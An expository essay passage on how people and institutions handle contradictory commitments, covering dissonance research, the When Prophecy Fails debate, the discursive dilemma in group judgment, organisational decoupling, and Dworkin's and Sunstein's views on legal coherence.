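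To check that this happens with real people, Chen and Risen had some participants rate everything twice before choosing. Ratings of the options people later chose still rose from the first round to the second, relative to those they later rejected, even though they hadn't yet made the choice.

Chen and Risen also offered a mathematical proof that stable preferences would produce this pattern. In 2015 Carlos Alós-Ferrer and Fei Shi showed that the proof doesn't hold in general. The second row of the table illustrates why the claim needs some such limit, since the products there move closer together. A free-choice experiment can show change where there is none, but whether it does depends on which options researchers compare and on what the errors in people's ratings are like.

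### Experiments without the flaw

Researchers have since found several ways around the problem. One is to use Chen and Risen's second group, which chose last, as a control and count only the shift beyond what that group shows. Another is to make the choice uninformative. In 2010, Tali Sharot and colleagues told people that two holiday destinations would flash on a screen too quickly to see consciously, and asked them to pick one. In fact the screen showed nonsense, so the choice couldn't reveal which destination they liked. People still rated the destination they thought they had picked higher than they had before, but not when a computer had picked for them. Louisa Egan and colleagues got a similar result with children and monkeys that couldn't see the options when they chose.

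Alós-Ferrer and colleagues used a third method. To make someone choose the toaster, they paired it with something she liked much less, and to make her reject the radio, they paired it with something she liked much more. Her ratings of the toaster and the radio still moved apart, even though both choices were predictable and so gave no evidence of which of the two she preferred.

In 2021 Maya Enisman, Hila Shpitzer and Tali Kleiman combined 43 studies that avoided the flaw and found an average effect of about 0.4 standard deviations. So choosing something seems to make people like it more. This evidence is much better than what the induced-compliance experiments now provide, because it comes from several designs that rule out the main alternative explanation.

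Whether inconsistency causes the change is less clear. People in Sharot's experiment had no reasons for their choice, so they had not overridden any reasons that they would then need to explain away. Bem's theory handles this case more easily, since someone who believes she picked Greece over Thailand without seeing either option may infer that she was drawn to Greece. Festinger could answer that she still knows Thailand has good beaches, and that this clashes with having turned it down. To separate the two explanations, researchers would have to show that discomfort comes before the change in attitude and that removing it prevents the change, using groups of far more than ten people.

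Coming to like an option more after choosing it needn't be a mistake. In Chang's example, neither law nor philosophy is the better career, and a woman who picks law has no reason to think she has discovered a hidden advantage in it. If she comes to like law more because she picked it, her reasons allow that preference but don't require it. Harmon-Jones's theory suggests that the preference may help her stick with her training. The change would be worse if her evidence had favoured philosophy, because it would make it harder for her to notice that she had chosen badly.

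## How people reduce dissonance or live with contradictions

Most experiments on dissonance have measured whether people change their attitudes. Festinger's theory was broader, and FORRT's *Cognitive Dissonance*, a chapter in an open textbook, describes how quickly researchers narrowed it. People have other ways of getting rid of the discomfort, and some live with a contradiction for years, untroubled.

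### Six responses to eating meat

Leo eats meat most days. He also thinks it's wrong to make animals suffer for pleasure, and he knows that farmed pigs often suffer. Psychologists call this the meat paradox. Leo could respond in at least six ways, and most of them could be either a repair or a rationalisation, depending on his grounds:

| Response | What Leo might think | What would make it a repair |
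|---|---|---|
| Change the attitude | Pigs don't feel much | Evidence about pigs |
| Change the behaviour | I'll stop buying pork | Good grounds for his belief about suffering |
| Add a justification | I need the protein | A medical reason to eat meat |
| Make it trivial | There are bigger problems | A comparison he would also accept about dogs |
| Deny responsibility | The shops would sell it anyway | Evidence that his purchases change nothing |
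| Distract himself | What's on television? | Nothing |

Festinger's formula for dissonance, D / (D + C), where D is the weight of dissonant thoughts and C the weight of consonant ones, treats several ways of reducing dissonance alike. Suppose Leo's thoughts about suffering pigs have a weight of 6 and his enjoyment of bacon a weight of 2, so his dissonance is 6/8, or 0.75. If he persuades himself that he needs the protein, and this belief has a weight of 4, his dissonance falls to 6/12, or 0.5. If he decides instead that pigs feel very little, and the weight of his thoughts about their suffering falls to 2, his dissonance is 2/4, also 0.5. The formula gives these results whether or not either belief is true.

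Some experiments suggest that people change their minds about animals for reasons that are not evidence about what the animals can feel. In 2010 Steve Loughnan, Nick Haslam and Brock Bastian had people eat either dried beef or nuts and then asked them about animals. The people who had eaten beef thought that a cow deserved less moral consideration than the people who had eaten nuts did. In a later experiment by the same group, meat eaters attributed less of a mind to a grazing animal if they had read that it was going to slaughter than if they had read that it was moving to another field.

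The justifications people give for eating meat vary in quality. Jared Piazza and colleagues found in 2015 that between 83 and 91 percent of them appealed to meat being natural, normal, necessary or nice. A doctor could tell Leo whether meat is necessary for him, but the fact that eating it is normal doesn't answer his worry about suffering.

Leo's point about the shops has some force, since no supermarket will notice one missing chicken. But suppose the supermarket orders chickens in batches of 1,000 and cancels a batch each time sales have fallen by 1,000. If Leo buys one chicken fewer, he has about a one-in-a-thousand chance of triggering a cancellation, so on average he reduces the order by about one chicken. Real supply chains are messier, so he might still be right, but he would have to look into it, and someone who only wants to feel better has no motive to do that.

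### What decides between the responses

*Dealing with dissonance* (McGrath, 2017) divides the factors that may affect which of these responses people choose into features of the response and features of whatever caused the dissonance. Responses differ in effort, for example. Giving up meat takes effort every day, while thinking about something else takes hardly any. Causes differ in how easily people can avoid them. Leo can switch off a documentary about pig farms more easily than he can ignore his daughter when she asks him at dinner where bacon comes from. McGrath recommends experiments that offer people several responses, since a study that measures only attitudes will miss people who dismissed the matter as unimportant.

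A 1995 study by Linda Simon, Jeff Greenberg and Jack Brehm tested students who had written essays against their own opinions. The students tended to use the first way of reducing dissonance they were offered. If a questionnaire first let them say that the issue was unimportant, they said so and had less need to change their opinion. If this result holds, convenience often matters more than reasons. But the study is weak evidence because it relied on the induced-compliance method, which did badly in the test by 39 laboratories.

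People may also deny a problem because they feel unable to change it. Jacobin's *The Political Economy of Cognitive Dissonance* (2026) argues that this is common and that it weakens the solidarity people would need to change the problem. Leo might start doubting that pigs suffer because he has concluded that he can't help them.

People change their behaviour more readily when easier ways to reduce dissonance are unavailable. In induced-hypocrisy experiments, participants argue publicly for a practice they already believe in, then recall times they didn't follow it. In 1994 Jeff Stone and colleagues had students record a talk urging teenagers to use condoms. Of the students who both gave the talk and recalled their own lapses, 83 percent bought condoms afterwards, compared with half or fewer of those who did only one of these things or neither.

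Unlike the students who praised a dull task, these students could still change their behaviour, though they could hardly drop an opinion they had just defended.

People who feel hypocritical may try to make up for it with an unrelated good deed instead of changing their behavior. In a 1997 study, Stone and colleagues made students feel hypocritical about condom use. Some students could only donate to a homeless charity, and most did. Others could either donate or buy condoms, and most bought condoms. Donating may have made students feel better about themselves, but it didn't reduce their risk of infection.

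The 1994 experiment had fewer than 20 students per group, a weakness it shares with the older dissonance research. But a 2019 meta-analysis of 29 studies by Daniel Priolo and colleagues found an effect on both intentions and behaviour. The method presumably works just as well when people preach bad principles, so it improves their behaviour only if the principles are right.

### *When Prophecy Fails*

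*When Prophecy Fails* (1956), by Festinger, Henry Riecken and Stanley Schachter, is the most famous account of people keeping a belief after it was refuted. Dorothy Martin, a housewife near Chicago, believed that aliens had sent her messages saying that a flood would devastate North America on 21 December 1954 and that flying saucers would rescue her followers beforehand. Her most important followers were Charles Laughead, a doctor at Michigan State University's health centre, and his wife Lillian. The three psychologists and several paid observers joined the group by pretending to believe.

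According to the book, the group did little to win converts before the flood was due and turned away most reporters. The saucers didn't come. Early on the 21st, Martin received a new message saying that God had called off the flood because the group had spread so much light. Her followers then contacted the press themselves. The book argues that people like Laughead, who had lost his job over the prophecy, had gone too far to admit a mistake and needed new converts to support their belief.

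The authors expected this reaction only under five conditions. People must believe deeply, have taken steps that are hard to undo, believe something specific enough for events to refute, recognise that events have refuted it, and have fellow believers to support them.

In *Debunking "When Prophecy Fails"*, Kelly (2025) compared the book with UFO magazines from the time and with the researchers' notes, newly available in Festinger's papers. He concluded that the book's central claims are false and that its authors knew it.

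The group had been looking for converts for months. In the spring of 1954, Martin's aliens were already telling her to spread the news. According to the book, apparently none of the more than fifty recipients of a letter Laughead sent in August published it, but *Roundhouse* magazine printed it in September. The researchers' notes describe Laughead and others trying to convert five teenage boys, who were told they were among the only 144,000 people who would be saved.

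The book also describes similar events in different ways. In early December, Martin and a follower spent over an hour explaining the prediction to a man who came to sell cemetery plots. On 18 December, after the saucers had failed to arrive when first expected, she spent an hour and a half with an Air Force sergeant. The book treats the first visit as part of a quiet period and the second as an example of how the group recruited.

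The researchers also steered the group. Martin called Riecken "Brother Henry" and told him he was God's favourite son. On the night the prophecy failed, Riecken mocked her first attempt to explain it and walked out. Laughead followed him, and Riecken pretended to be losing his faith and asked for help. Laughead said that he himself had given up just about everything and couldn't let himself doubt. Martin brightened up and wrote the message about the cancelled flood only after Riecken went back in and announced that his doubts were gone. Another observer had invented a dream in which a shining man saved her from a flood, and Martin took this as independent confirmation.

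The belief didn't last. In 1955 Martin told a UFO magazine that she hadn't really expected a saucer to pick her up physically. The group broke up, and the 24 volumes of her teachings that later followers compiled contain no defense of the prophecy or of the message that explained its failure.

Kelly's case is strongest on recruiting, where the researchers' notes contradict their book, and weaker on belief. He accepts that members may have kept believing for several days, and he found no record of the Laugheads formally recanting. Charles Laughead suggested afterwards that "maybe it was our spirits that were lifted". Kelly treats this as backing down, but Laughead could also have been reinterpreting the prophecy to save it, as Festinger's theory predicts.

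The historian Aaron Gulyas objects in The Debrief's *Alarm Bells Went Off* that Kelly focuses too much on recruiting. He thinks Martin and the Laugheads became more committed to UFOs after the failure, and that flaws in the study weaken the idea of dissonance less than Kelly supposes. Kelly answers that the events of December 1954 didn't refute a belief in UFOs. *When Prophecy Fails* applied the same standard to the Millerites, American Christians who expected Jesus to return in 1844. It treated his absence as refuting their prophecy, not Christianity.

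The Harmon-Joneses point out in *Cognitive Dissonance and Journalism* that Festinger never claimed such beliefs would always intensify or last for ever. They also cite a 1975 experiment in which Christians who accepted an article denying that Jesus was the son of God came to believe in his divinity more strongly. But the participants decided for themselves whether to accept the article, so those who did may have differed from the others to begin with. Martin and the Laugheads seem to have met all five conditions. If even they soon stopped defending the prophecy, the conditions don't help much in predicting what believers will do.

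### Other prophecies, and other ordeals

Many scholars of religion agreed with Festinger that groups usually survive a failed prophecy. J. Gordon Melton wrote in 1985 that within religious groups "prophecy seldom fails". In *Failed Prophecies Are Fatal* (2025), Kelly argues that this impression comes from survivorship bias, because groups that collapse are harder to find and study. Even among the published cases, he finds that the group most often ended. Kelly reports that of the five groups Melton cited as survivors, two disintegrated immediately, one shrank badly, and the fate of another can't be verified.

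Some groups continue after a prophecy fails. On 29 April 1980, members of a Baha'i sect went into fallout shelters to wait for a nuclear war that they expected to kill a third of humanity in its first hour. The sect lost members and enthusiasm when the war didn't come, but it continued, and Balch, Domitrovich and colleagues (1997), in *Fifteen Years of Failed Prophecy*, followed it through many more disappointments. Jehovah's Witnesses have revised their calculations several times, and Chryssides (2010), in *How Prophecy Succeeds*, argues that the Witnesses don't understand prophecy as a prediction that can fail. This fits Kelly's finding that groups do better when they base their prophecies on scripture than when they depend on a leader's private revelations. Believers who calculate a date from the Bible can attribute a wrong date to a mistake in their calculations.

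We can't judge how much damage a failed prophecy does unless we also know how long such groups last without one. Kelly himself mentions that flying-saucer clubs in the 1950s often folded within months. Martin also left the Chicago area because she faced commitment to a mental hospital. Her group might have broken up even if she had never named a date.

Dissonance theory also predicts that people who suffer to join a group will value it more. In 1959 Elliot Aronson and Judson Mills made some women read obscene words aloud before they could join a discussion group, which turned out to be very dull. These women liked the group more than women who had got in easily did. According to an article in The Atlantic, people who think of themselves as smart find it hard to accept that they worked to get into a stupid group, so they look for its good points.

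Evidence from outside the laboratory is less favourable to dissonance theory. *Cults, Conscripts, and College Boys* reports that military conscription doesn't lead people to justify what they had to do, in democracies or under authoritarian governments, and that fraternities with more hazing don't have more solidarity. Conscripts had no choice, so Festinger would have expected little dissonance. Fraternities are a fairer test of the theory, because students choose to join them.

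### Opinions that don't hang together

Leo wouldn't feel uncomfortable if he didn't see a connection between his opinions and his lunch. The political scientist Philip Converse argued in 1964 that most Americans don't see such connections between their political opinions. He called opinions "constrained" to the extent that knowing one of them helps you predict the others. He gave the government's budget as an example of a logical constraint, since someone who wants higher spending, lower taxes and a smaller deficit can't have all three.

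Converse found that opinions on different domestic issues had an average correlation of 0.53 among 1958 candidates for Congress but only 0.23 among the general public. But a weak correlation doesn't mean that people are inconsistent. A voter who wants both strict gun laws and low taxes has an unusual combination of views for an American, yet a government could easily give her both. The candidates' opinions may be correlated mostly because their parties offer them as a package.

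Converse also found that many people's answers changed from one interview to the next. The same people answered the same questions in 1956, 1958 and 1960, and on a typical issue only about thirteen in twenty took the same side in successive interviews, compared with the ten expected by chance. He concluded that many of them had no real opinion and were more or less guessing. If so, they had no contradiction to resolve, even if their answers conflicted.

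Christopher Achen replied to Converse in 1975 that flawed survey questions made people's opinions look unstable. If half the variation in answers reflects real opinions and half comes from vague wording, misreading or passing moods, people's answers in two interviews will correlate at only 0.5 even when nobody changes their mind. Averaging ten such questions raises the correlation to (10 × 0.5) / (1 + 9 × 0.5), or about 0.91. In 2008 Stephen Ansolabehere, Jonathan Rodden and James Snyder averaged many survey questions and found that voters' opinions were much more stable than Converse had thought.

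However, Sean Freeder, Gabriel Lenz and Shad Turney found in 2019 that opinions were stable mainly among people who knew which positions went with which party. Both sides may be partly right, because a voter can reliably lean left or right without having worked out a view on, say, public housing.

### Princess Diana, dead and alive

People who believe in conspiracy theories have a reputation for contradicting themselves more openly. In 2012 Michael Wood, Karen Douglas and Robbie Sutton reported that the more strongly students agreed that Princess Diana was murdered, the more they also agreed that she had faked her own death. They found a similar correlation between believing that Osama bin Laden was still alive and believing that he had died before American forces reached him. They suggested that contradictory theories go together because each fits a more general belief that the authorities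 are hiding something.

The correlation doesn't show that anyone believes both theories, although many readers concluded that some people do. Suppose ten people rate each theory from 1 (certainly false) to 7 (certainly true). Eight of them trust the official account and give both theories a 1. The other two think Diana was murdered and give that theory a 6, and they are suspicious enough of the official account to give the faked death a 2. The correlation between the two ratings is perfect, even though nobody believes that she faked her death.

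In 2023 Jan-Willem van Prooijen and colleagues found that the positive correlations came largely from the many people who reject both theories, and found little sign that people who believe one theory also tend to believe the other. Someone who takes both theories seriously can still be consistent. They could have a credence of 0.3 that Diana was murdered and 0.2 that she faked her death, leaving 0.5 for an accident.

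### Whether cultures differ

Kaiping Peng and Richard Nisbett argued in 1999 that Chinese people accept contradictions more readily than Americans do. In their experiments, Chinese students liked proverbs such as "too humble is half proud" more than American students did. The Chinese students were also more likely to find fault on both sides of a quarrel between a mother and her daughter.

In another experiment, students judged pairs of research findings that seemed to conflict. In a pair about overcrowded prisons, one report held that older prisoners had often committed very violent crimes and should stay in prison, and the other that they were less likely to reoffend and should be released first. American students who saw both findings became more confident in the one they already found more plausible, while Chinese students moved towards judging the two equally plausible.

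Neither reaction is obviously rational. A counterargument is no reason to become more confident in a claim, and denying a weak claim doesn't make it more plausible. The two reports are also compatible, since a man who committed a violent crime at 25 may be harmless at 70. So the experiment measured how students handle conflicting considerations more than whether they accept contradictions.

Later tests have cast doubt on the difference. Hugo Mercier and colleagues repeated two of the experiments in 2015, added a new one, and found that Chinese and French participants behaved similarly. Other researchers have suggested that the proverbs differed in how poetic they were. *Influence of Self-Construal and Culture on Cognitive Dissonance* predicts stronger dissonance effects in individualistic countries, but results hardly varied across the 39 laboratories whose data it uses.

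### Ambivalence, measured and felt

Leo may simply be ambivalent about meat, and an argument against eating it can make him more ambivalent before it makes him less so. The formula for ambivalence is (P + N)/2 − |P − N|, where P is his rating of the good side of eating meat and N is his rating of the bad side. Suppose he rates the good side 5 out of 6 and the bad side 4, which gives a score of 4.5 − 1, or 3.5. After a film about slaughterhouses, he raises the bad side to 5, and his score rises to 5 − 0, or 5. If he later loses his taste for meat and lowers the good side to 1, his score drops to 3 − 4, or −1.

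A high ambivalence score doesn't mean that Leo feels torn. In 2002, Ian Newby-Clark, Ian McGregor and Mark Zanna found that people's scores matched their feelings more closely when their conflicting views came to mind quickly and at the same time. In 2009, Frenk van Harreveld and colleagues found that people with mixed views on a policy sweated more than others if they had to take a side, but not if they could leave the question open. Leo can probably live comfortably with his ambivalence until he has to choose what to eat.

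Philosophers disagree about whether ambivalence is a fault, but it seems to help with some judgements. In a 2013 study by Laura Rees and colleagues, people who felt emotionally ambivalent made more accurate estimates, apparently because they were more open to other points of view. In 2021 Iris Schneider and colleagues found that people who are often ambivalent were less likely to attribute someone's behaviour to character while ignoring the circumstances. The second result is only a correlation, so it may be that careful people notice more sides to a question.

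## How institutions act on contradictory commitments

A court can contradict itself even if each of its judges is perfectly consistent. Suppose three judges must decide whether a man is liable for breach of contract. By law, he is liable if and only if there was a valid contract and he broke it. The judges vote as follows:

| | Valid contract? | Breach? | Liable? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge 1 | Yes | No | No |
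| Judge 2 | No | Yes | No |
| Judge 3 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

A majority thinks there was a contract, a majority thinks the defendant broke it, and a majority thinks he isn't liable. No judge holds all three views. The combination arises because different pairs of judges make up the first two majorities, and only Judge 3 belongs to both. Philosophers call this the discursive dilemma.

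### No voting rule always works

The judges might look for a better rule than majority voting. List and Pettit (2002), in *Aggregating Sets of Judgments*, proved that no rule can meet all of these conditions:

- **Universal domain**: the rule accepts any combination of members' views, as long as each member's own views are complete, consistent and closed under logic.
- **Anonymity**: it makes no difference which member holds which views.
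- **Systematicity**: the rule treats all statements alike, so if the same members accept two statements, the group accepts both or neither.
- **Completeness**: for every statement on the agenda, the group accepts either it or its negation.
- **Consistency**: the group never accepts both a statement and its negation.
- **Deductive closure**: the group accepts every statement on the agenda that follows from others it accepts.

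The case of the three judges shows why. Two of them accept "there was a contract", two accept "there was a breach", and two accept "there was not both a contract and a breach". Anonymity and systematicity together require the court to treat statements with equal numbers of supporters the same way, so it must accept all three or none. If it accepts all three, it contradicts itself. If it accepts none, completeness requires it to accept that there was both a contract and a breach. By closure it must then accept that there was a contract, which is one of the three statements it did not accept.

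The same argument works for any larger odd number of judges, because we can add pairs of judges whose opposite views cancel out. With an even number, the argument is simpler, since the judges may split equally between "both" and "not both".

Groups can avoid this problem by giving up one of the conditions. They can give up anonymity by letting one member decide everything, or universal domain if their members' views are similar enough. For example, suppose an odd number of members can be lined up so that, on every question, those who say yes stand on one side and those who say no on the other. The majority then always agrees with the member in the middle, whose views are consistent.

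A group can also give up completeness by requiring a larger majority. If it has three questions to settle and accepts only what more than two-thirds of its members accept, consistency is guaranteed. Fewer than a third of the members then reject each accepted statement, so at least one member must accept them all. The rule about doubts, which explained why Ravi's two beliefs are worse than the historian's 301, uses the same arithmetic. But in a court of three, "more than two-thirds" means everyone, and these judges are not unanimous on any question, so they could not reach a verdict.

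### Voting on premises or on conclusions

The remaining option is to give up systematicity and treat some questions as more basic than others. If the judges vote only on whether there was a contract and whether the man breached it, and deduce the verdict from those votes, he is liable. If they vote only on the verdict, he is not liable.

Voting on the premises gives the court reasons that support its verdict, but it can produce results that nobody wants. In another example from List and Pettit, three workers who own their company consider giving up a pay rise to buy a guard against electrocution. They agree that this is worthwhile only if the danger is serious, the guard is effective and they can afford the loss. Each worker doubts a different one of these premises. Every premise therefore passes by two votes to one, and the workers lose a pay rise that all three wanted to keep.

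It also rewards insincere voting. Judge 1 thinks the man isn't liable, and he can get that verdict by pretending to doubt that there was a contract, because that premise then fails. Members may also disagree about which questions are the premises, since one member may start from a claim that another reaches as a conclusion.

Real courts often vote on the outcome and accept the consequences. In 1949, the US Supreme Court had to decide whether Congress could let residents of Washington, D.C., bring certain lawsuits in federal courts. The Constitution mentions suits between citizens of different states, and the city isn't a state in the ordinary sense. The justices considered two grounds for upholding the law:

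| Justices | The city counts as a state | Congress has another power to do this | The law is valid |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two | Yes | No | Yes |
| Three | No | Yes | Yes |
| Four | No | No | No |
| Majority | No | No | Yes |

The Court upheld the law by five votes to four, although a majority rejected each of the two grounds for doing so. Justice Felix Frankfurter complained in his dissent that "conflicting minorities in combination bring to pass a result".

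### Whether a group must be consistent to be an agent

List and Pettit think that a group with aims of its own can't keep holding contradictory commitments. Suppose a political party decides, in separate majority votes, to cut taxes, to spend more on defence, not to cut other spending and not to borrow. No government could carry out that programme. Each member's own programme may still be workable, because each voted against a different part of the party's.

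In *Group Agency* (2011), List and Pettit argue that we treat a group as an agent only if it corrects inconsistencies like this. It could do so with a straw vote. After each vote, members check the result against the party's earlier positions and, if they conflict, vote on which position to revise. List and Pettit conclude that a rational group's attitudes can't be a simple tally of its members' attitudes, and that groups are therefore agents in their own right.

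The 1949 case is a problem for this argument. Flanagan (2017), in *What do aggregation results really reveal about group agency?*, points out that people had no difficulty saying what the Supreme Court had decided, even though majorities of the justices rejected every reason for the decision. He also argues that we can find out what a group intends only from its members' votes and the rule for counting them, because a group, unlike a person, can't tell us what it thinks. We attribute the resulting decision to the group even if it doesn't fit the group's beliefs. Flanagan concludes that group agency is less rational than individual agency, but he keeps a minimum standard of rationality, because we wouldn't say that a group with cyclic preferences had formed an intention.

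Flanagan is right that one inconsistency doesn't stop a court from acting, just as Ravi is still an agent despite his inconsistent views on tax. But the justices' disagreement left lower courts with a result and no agreed reason to apply in the next case. A group that often decided this way would lack much of what List and Pettit want from a group agent, because it would be hard for others to predict its decisions or hold it to its word.

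### Taking goals in turn

Richard Cyert and James March doubted that organisations ever settle their internal conflicts. In *A Behavioral Theory of the Firm* (1963), they described a firm as a shifting coalition of people with different goals. The firm handles these differences through what they called the quasi-resolution of conflict. *Content and process* (2023), a review of research in this tradition, breaks quasi-resolution down into several methods.

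Suppose a company's sales staff want to fill every order quickly, while its factory managers want long, steady production runs. The company can let each department pursue its own goal. It can also take the goals in turn, rushing orders through after customers complain and going back to long runs once costs rise. Or it can fill a warehouse with stock, so that sales can deliver quickly without disturbing the factory. Cyert and March called spare resources like these "slack". If the company has to sell the warehouse, the two goals will conflict again.

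The departments resemble the fragments of a divided mind, except that the people in one department usually know what the other wants but aren't responsible for it.

According to *Content and process*, Obloj and Sengul found in 2020 that firms pursuing more goals at once were less likely to improve on any given one. This held for market share, costs and exports, but not for revenue or profit margins.

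Firms also don't always deal with their goals one at a time. In a 2019 study of how airlines changed their fleets, Gaba and Greve found that low profits made airlines respond more strongly to safety problems, even though replacing aircraft models that have poor safety records is expensive. They argue that managers in trouble concentrate on whatever threatens the company's survival, and a crash could put a weak airline out of business.

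A 2016 study by Rowley and colleagues found a different pattern for corporate governance ratings. Companies with both poor profits and poor ratings were the least likely to adopt practices that raise the ratings. This fits the same explanation if a bad governance rating, unlike a crash, rarely ruins a company. But nobody observed the managers' reasons directly, and a company short of money may have had other things to pay for.

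### Policies on paper

John Meyer and Brian Rowan argued in 1977 that organisations often adopt formal policies because outsiders expect them, then keep those policies separate from daily work. Sociologists call this decoupling. A school may check carefully that its teachers have the right certificates and its courses the right titles, but rarely inspect what happens in the classroom. The school looks proper to officials and parents, and teachers can adapt to their pupils. The arrangement depends on trust, since close inspection would expose the gap between policy and practice.

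In *The Organization of Hypocrisy* (1989), the Swedish organisation theorist Nils Brunsson argued that organisations can satisfy some demands in talk, others in decisions and others in action. For example, in a city where residents want cleaner air and businesses want a new road, the mayor might give speeches about clean air, the council might vote for a target to reduce traffic in fifteen years' time, and builders might start on the road.

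Brunsson thought the speeches and the target could make the city less likely, rather than more, to reduce traffic, because residents who have won a target may stop protesting about the road. He didn't regard the inconsistency as simply a vice, since a council that had to be consistent might have to ignore one side altogether. But the council could also have compromised openly, for example by building a smaller road, and the residents would then have known what they were getting.

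James Westphal and Edward Zajac found a similar pattern in a 1994 study of 570 large American companies over two decades. Many of the companies adopted plans to tie the chief executive's pay to long-term performance, then made little or no use of them. In 1998 they reported that shareholders reacted well to the adoption of such plans and that adopting one made more substantial reforms less likely, which is roughly what Brunsson would predict.

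### When the gap closes

Companies are more likely to do what they announce when someone can make them do it. Westphal and Zajac (2001) studied companies that had announced plans to buy back their own shares. Companies were less likely to carry out these plans if the chief executive had power over the board, or if the company's leaders knew from experience or from their contacts that a company could announce a buyback without going through with it.

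An institution's own staff can also close the gap between its official policy and its practice. András Tilcsik described a government agency in a post-communist country that officially adopted a new way of allocating its budget but kept using the old one. To keep up appearances, it hired people who understood the new method. They also believed in it, and as they gained influence, the agency started to use it.

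Closing the gap between official policy and practice isn't always an improvement. Tim Hallett spent two years observing an American primary school where teachers had long worked as they saw fit, whatever the official policy on accountability. When a new principal began to enforce the policy, teachers no longer knew what to expect, and many turned against her.

Leaving a gap between commitments and practice can be worse. Tammy MacLean and Michael Behnam studied a financial company that had a programme against misconduct but mostly did not put it into practice. The programme reassured outsiders, but employees learned not to take it seriously. Deceptive selling became routine, and the company eventually lost the public's trust as well.

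These are single cases, so they don't show how often decoupling does harm, but they suggest that it matters who relies on the policy. The school's teachers weren't hiding anything dangerous from the pupils, while the company's customers were counting on protection they didn't have.

### Dworkin and the checkerboard

Courts and legislatures have less freedom to say one thing and do another, because the law is supposed to treat similar people alike. Dworkin, who argued that values support one another, made a similar demand of the law in *Law's Empire* (1986). Under what he called integrity, a state should act on a single, coherent set of principles, even when its citizens disagree about which principles are right.

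His main argument concerns a strange kind of compromise. Suppose a country is divided over abortion, and its parliament bans abortion for women born in even years but allows it for women born in odd years. Dworkin called this a checkerboard statute. Most people would reject it at once, but it is surprisingly hard to say why:

- It isn't obviously unfair, since each side gets a share of the outcome. A simple majority vote might give one side everything.
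- People who think that abortion is unjust should prefer the compromise to a law that allows all abortions, because it prevents some of them. People who think that banning abortion is unjust should similarly prefer it to a complete ban.

Dworkin concluded that people must care about something besides fairness and just outcomes. The parliament would endorse a principle for some women and deny it for others, with no principle to justify the difference. He accepted some arbitrary lines. A city may allow parking on one side of the street on Mondays and the other on Tuesdays, because no one's rights are at stake. An abortion ban with an exception for rape is also different, because its supporters can offer a moral reason for the exception.

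Ordinary fairness seems enough to explain what is wrong with the abortion statute. A woman born in an even year can complain, without a theory of integrity, that the law treats her worse than her neighbour for no reason. Dworkin's demand goes further than fairness when the inconsistency lies between the principles behind different laws. He thought, for example, that judges shouldn't apply one theory of liability to drug companies and another to motorists. His ideal judge, Hercules, starts with the case before him and checks his answer against wider and wider areas of law.

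### Agreeing without a theory

Cass Sunstein thinks this asks too much of real judges, who have little time, disagree about deep principles, and may make serious mistakes if they try to rebuild whole areas of law. He defends "incompletely theorised agreements", in which people agree on an outcome or a modest rule without agreeing on why it is right. One judge may want to protect an endangered bird for its own sake and another because it might be useful to medicine. They can sign the same ruling without either having to tell the other that her deepest convictions are wrong.

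The members of the commission that wrote the US federal sentencing guidelines couldn't agree on how to rank crimes by the punishment they deserved, so they started from the sentences that judges had been giving. Stephen Breyer, who served on the commission and later on the Supreme Court, asked why it hadn't rationalised the whole system, and his short answer was that it couldn't.

Incompletely theorised agreements would also have helped in the 1949 case, but only partly. Five justices agreed on the outcome, which was enough to settle the lawsuit, but they didn't agree on even a modest rule for later cases. Sunstein's defence of such agreements is strongest when the people who agree on an outcome also agree on which other cases are similar.

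### Judgments that make sense one at a time

Sunstein later helped produce some of the best evidence on Dworkin's side. Sunstein, Kahneman and colleagues (2001), in *Predictably Incoherent Judgments*, asked whether legal judgments that seem sensible separately still seem sensible together. They gave each of 1,035 jury-eligible Texans a case in which a company had behaved badly. In one case, a five-year-old girl ate allergy pills from a bottle with a falsely labelled "childproof" cap, and the pills permanently weakened her lungs. In another, a carmaker sold 1,000 repainted luxury cars to a leasing business without mentioning the new paint. Each company made about $150 million a year, and a trial jury had already ordered it to pay $500,000 in compensation. Some participants rated how severely to punish the company, and others named a sum in dollars. All of them then compared their case with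 one involving the other kind of harm, and judged that case too.

Across three physical-injury cases, the median award averaged $1 million when people judged each case alone and $2.25 million when they compared it with a financial case. Awards in the financial cases didn't change significantly.

Sunstein and colleagues' explanation is that people judge a case against others of the same kind. Most people will say that an eagle is large and a cabin is small, because they compare the eagle with other birds and the cabin with other buildings. In the same way, people who see only the case of the repainted cars compare it with other business frauds. They don't consider that almost any business fraud is less serious than poisoning a child.

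A second problem arises when people turn their outrage into money. Sunstein and colleagues propose this formula:

punishment in dollars = outrageousness × severity of harm × translation factor

Suppose two juries would both give the child's case 6 for outrageousness and 5 for severity, which multiply to 30, and the car case 5 and 2, which multiply to 10. The first jury hears the child's case and multiplies its score by $50,000, so it awards $1.5 million. The second hears the car case and multiplies its score by $200,000, so it awards $2 million. The lesser wrong gets the larger punishment, even though the juries agree about both cases. These numbers are invented, but in an earlier experiment, mock juries considering the same case sometimes differed a hundredfold or more.

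The experiment doesn't show that $2.25 million is the right award, because it compared a physical injury with a less serious kind of harm, which makes the injury look worse. The researchers acknowledge that a lawyer who could choose the comparison could raise or lower the award. They also doubt that people already have a complete, coherent ranking of wrongs that someone could uncover. *Is Incoherence Outrageous?* is their reply to Mark Kelman, who questions how much coherence matters.

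Legislators seem to have the same trouble as juries. When the researchers compared federal penalties in 2001, the maximum fine was $7,000 for a serious breach of workplace safety rules and $25,000 for illegally importing a wild bird. The fines looked sensible within each area, where worse offences carried higher fines, but no one had compared the two areas.

Sunstein and colleagues admit that this gives "strong cognitive ammunition" to Dworkin, because judges who decide one case at a time will probably produce a pattern that they would reject if they saw it as a whole. But Sunstein and colleagues don't think most judges can do what Hercules does. They recommend commissions that would compare penalties across the whole government and correct the worst anomalies. This needs less agreement than a complete ranking of offences, since people who would never agree on such a ranking can still agree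 that a worker's life matters more than a bird's.

### Who notices and who pays

A person can notice that two of their commitments conflict. A father may feel uneasy about his bacon when his daughter asks where it comes from. In a government, one committee sets the fines for importing birds and another sets the fines for unsafe factories, so neither has a reason to feel uneasy. An official who compares the two may even face complaints that she is interfering in someone else's work. Even if Festinger was right that discomfort pushes people to resolve contradictions, it won't lead institutions to correct themselves unless somebody has the job of looking at both commitments.

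Divided labour also has advantages. A safety inspector who doesn't have to worry about an airline's profits is more likely to ground a dangerous plane. If one official balanced every goal, her decisions might be more consistent, but nobody would be there to argue with her when she got the balance wrong.

Institutions also have to explain their decisions in public. Courts publish their reasons, so a lawyer can find last year's ruling and ask why her client should be treated worse. This makes an institution's inconsistencies easier to find than those in a person's private thoughts. Having to explain decisions publicly also gives institutions a motive to hide inconsistencies, since a council that answers to both residents and businesses has more to gain from saying one thing and doing another.

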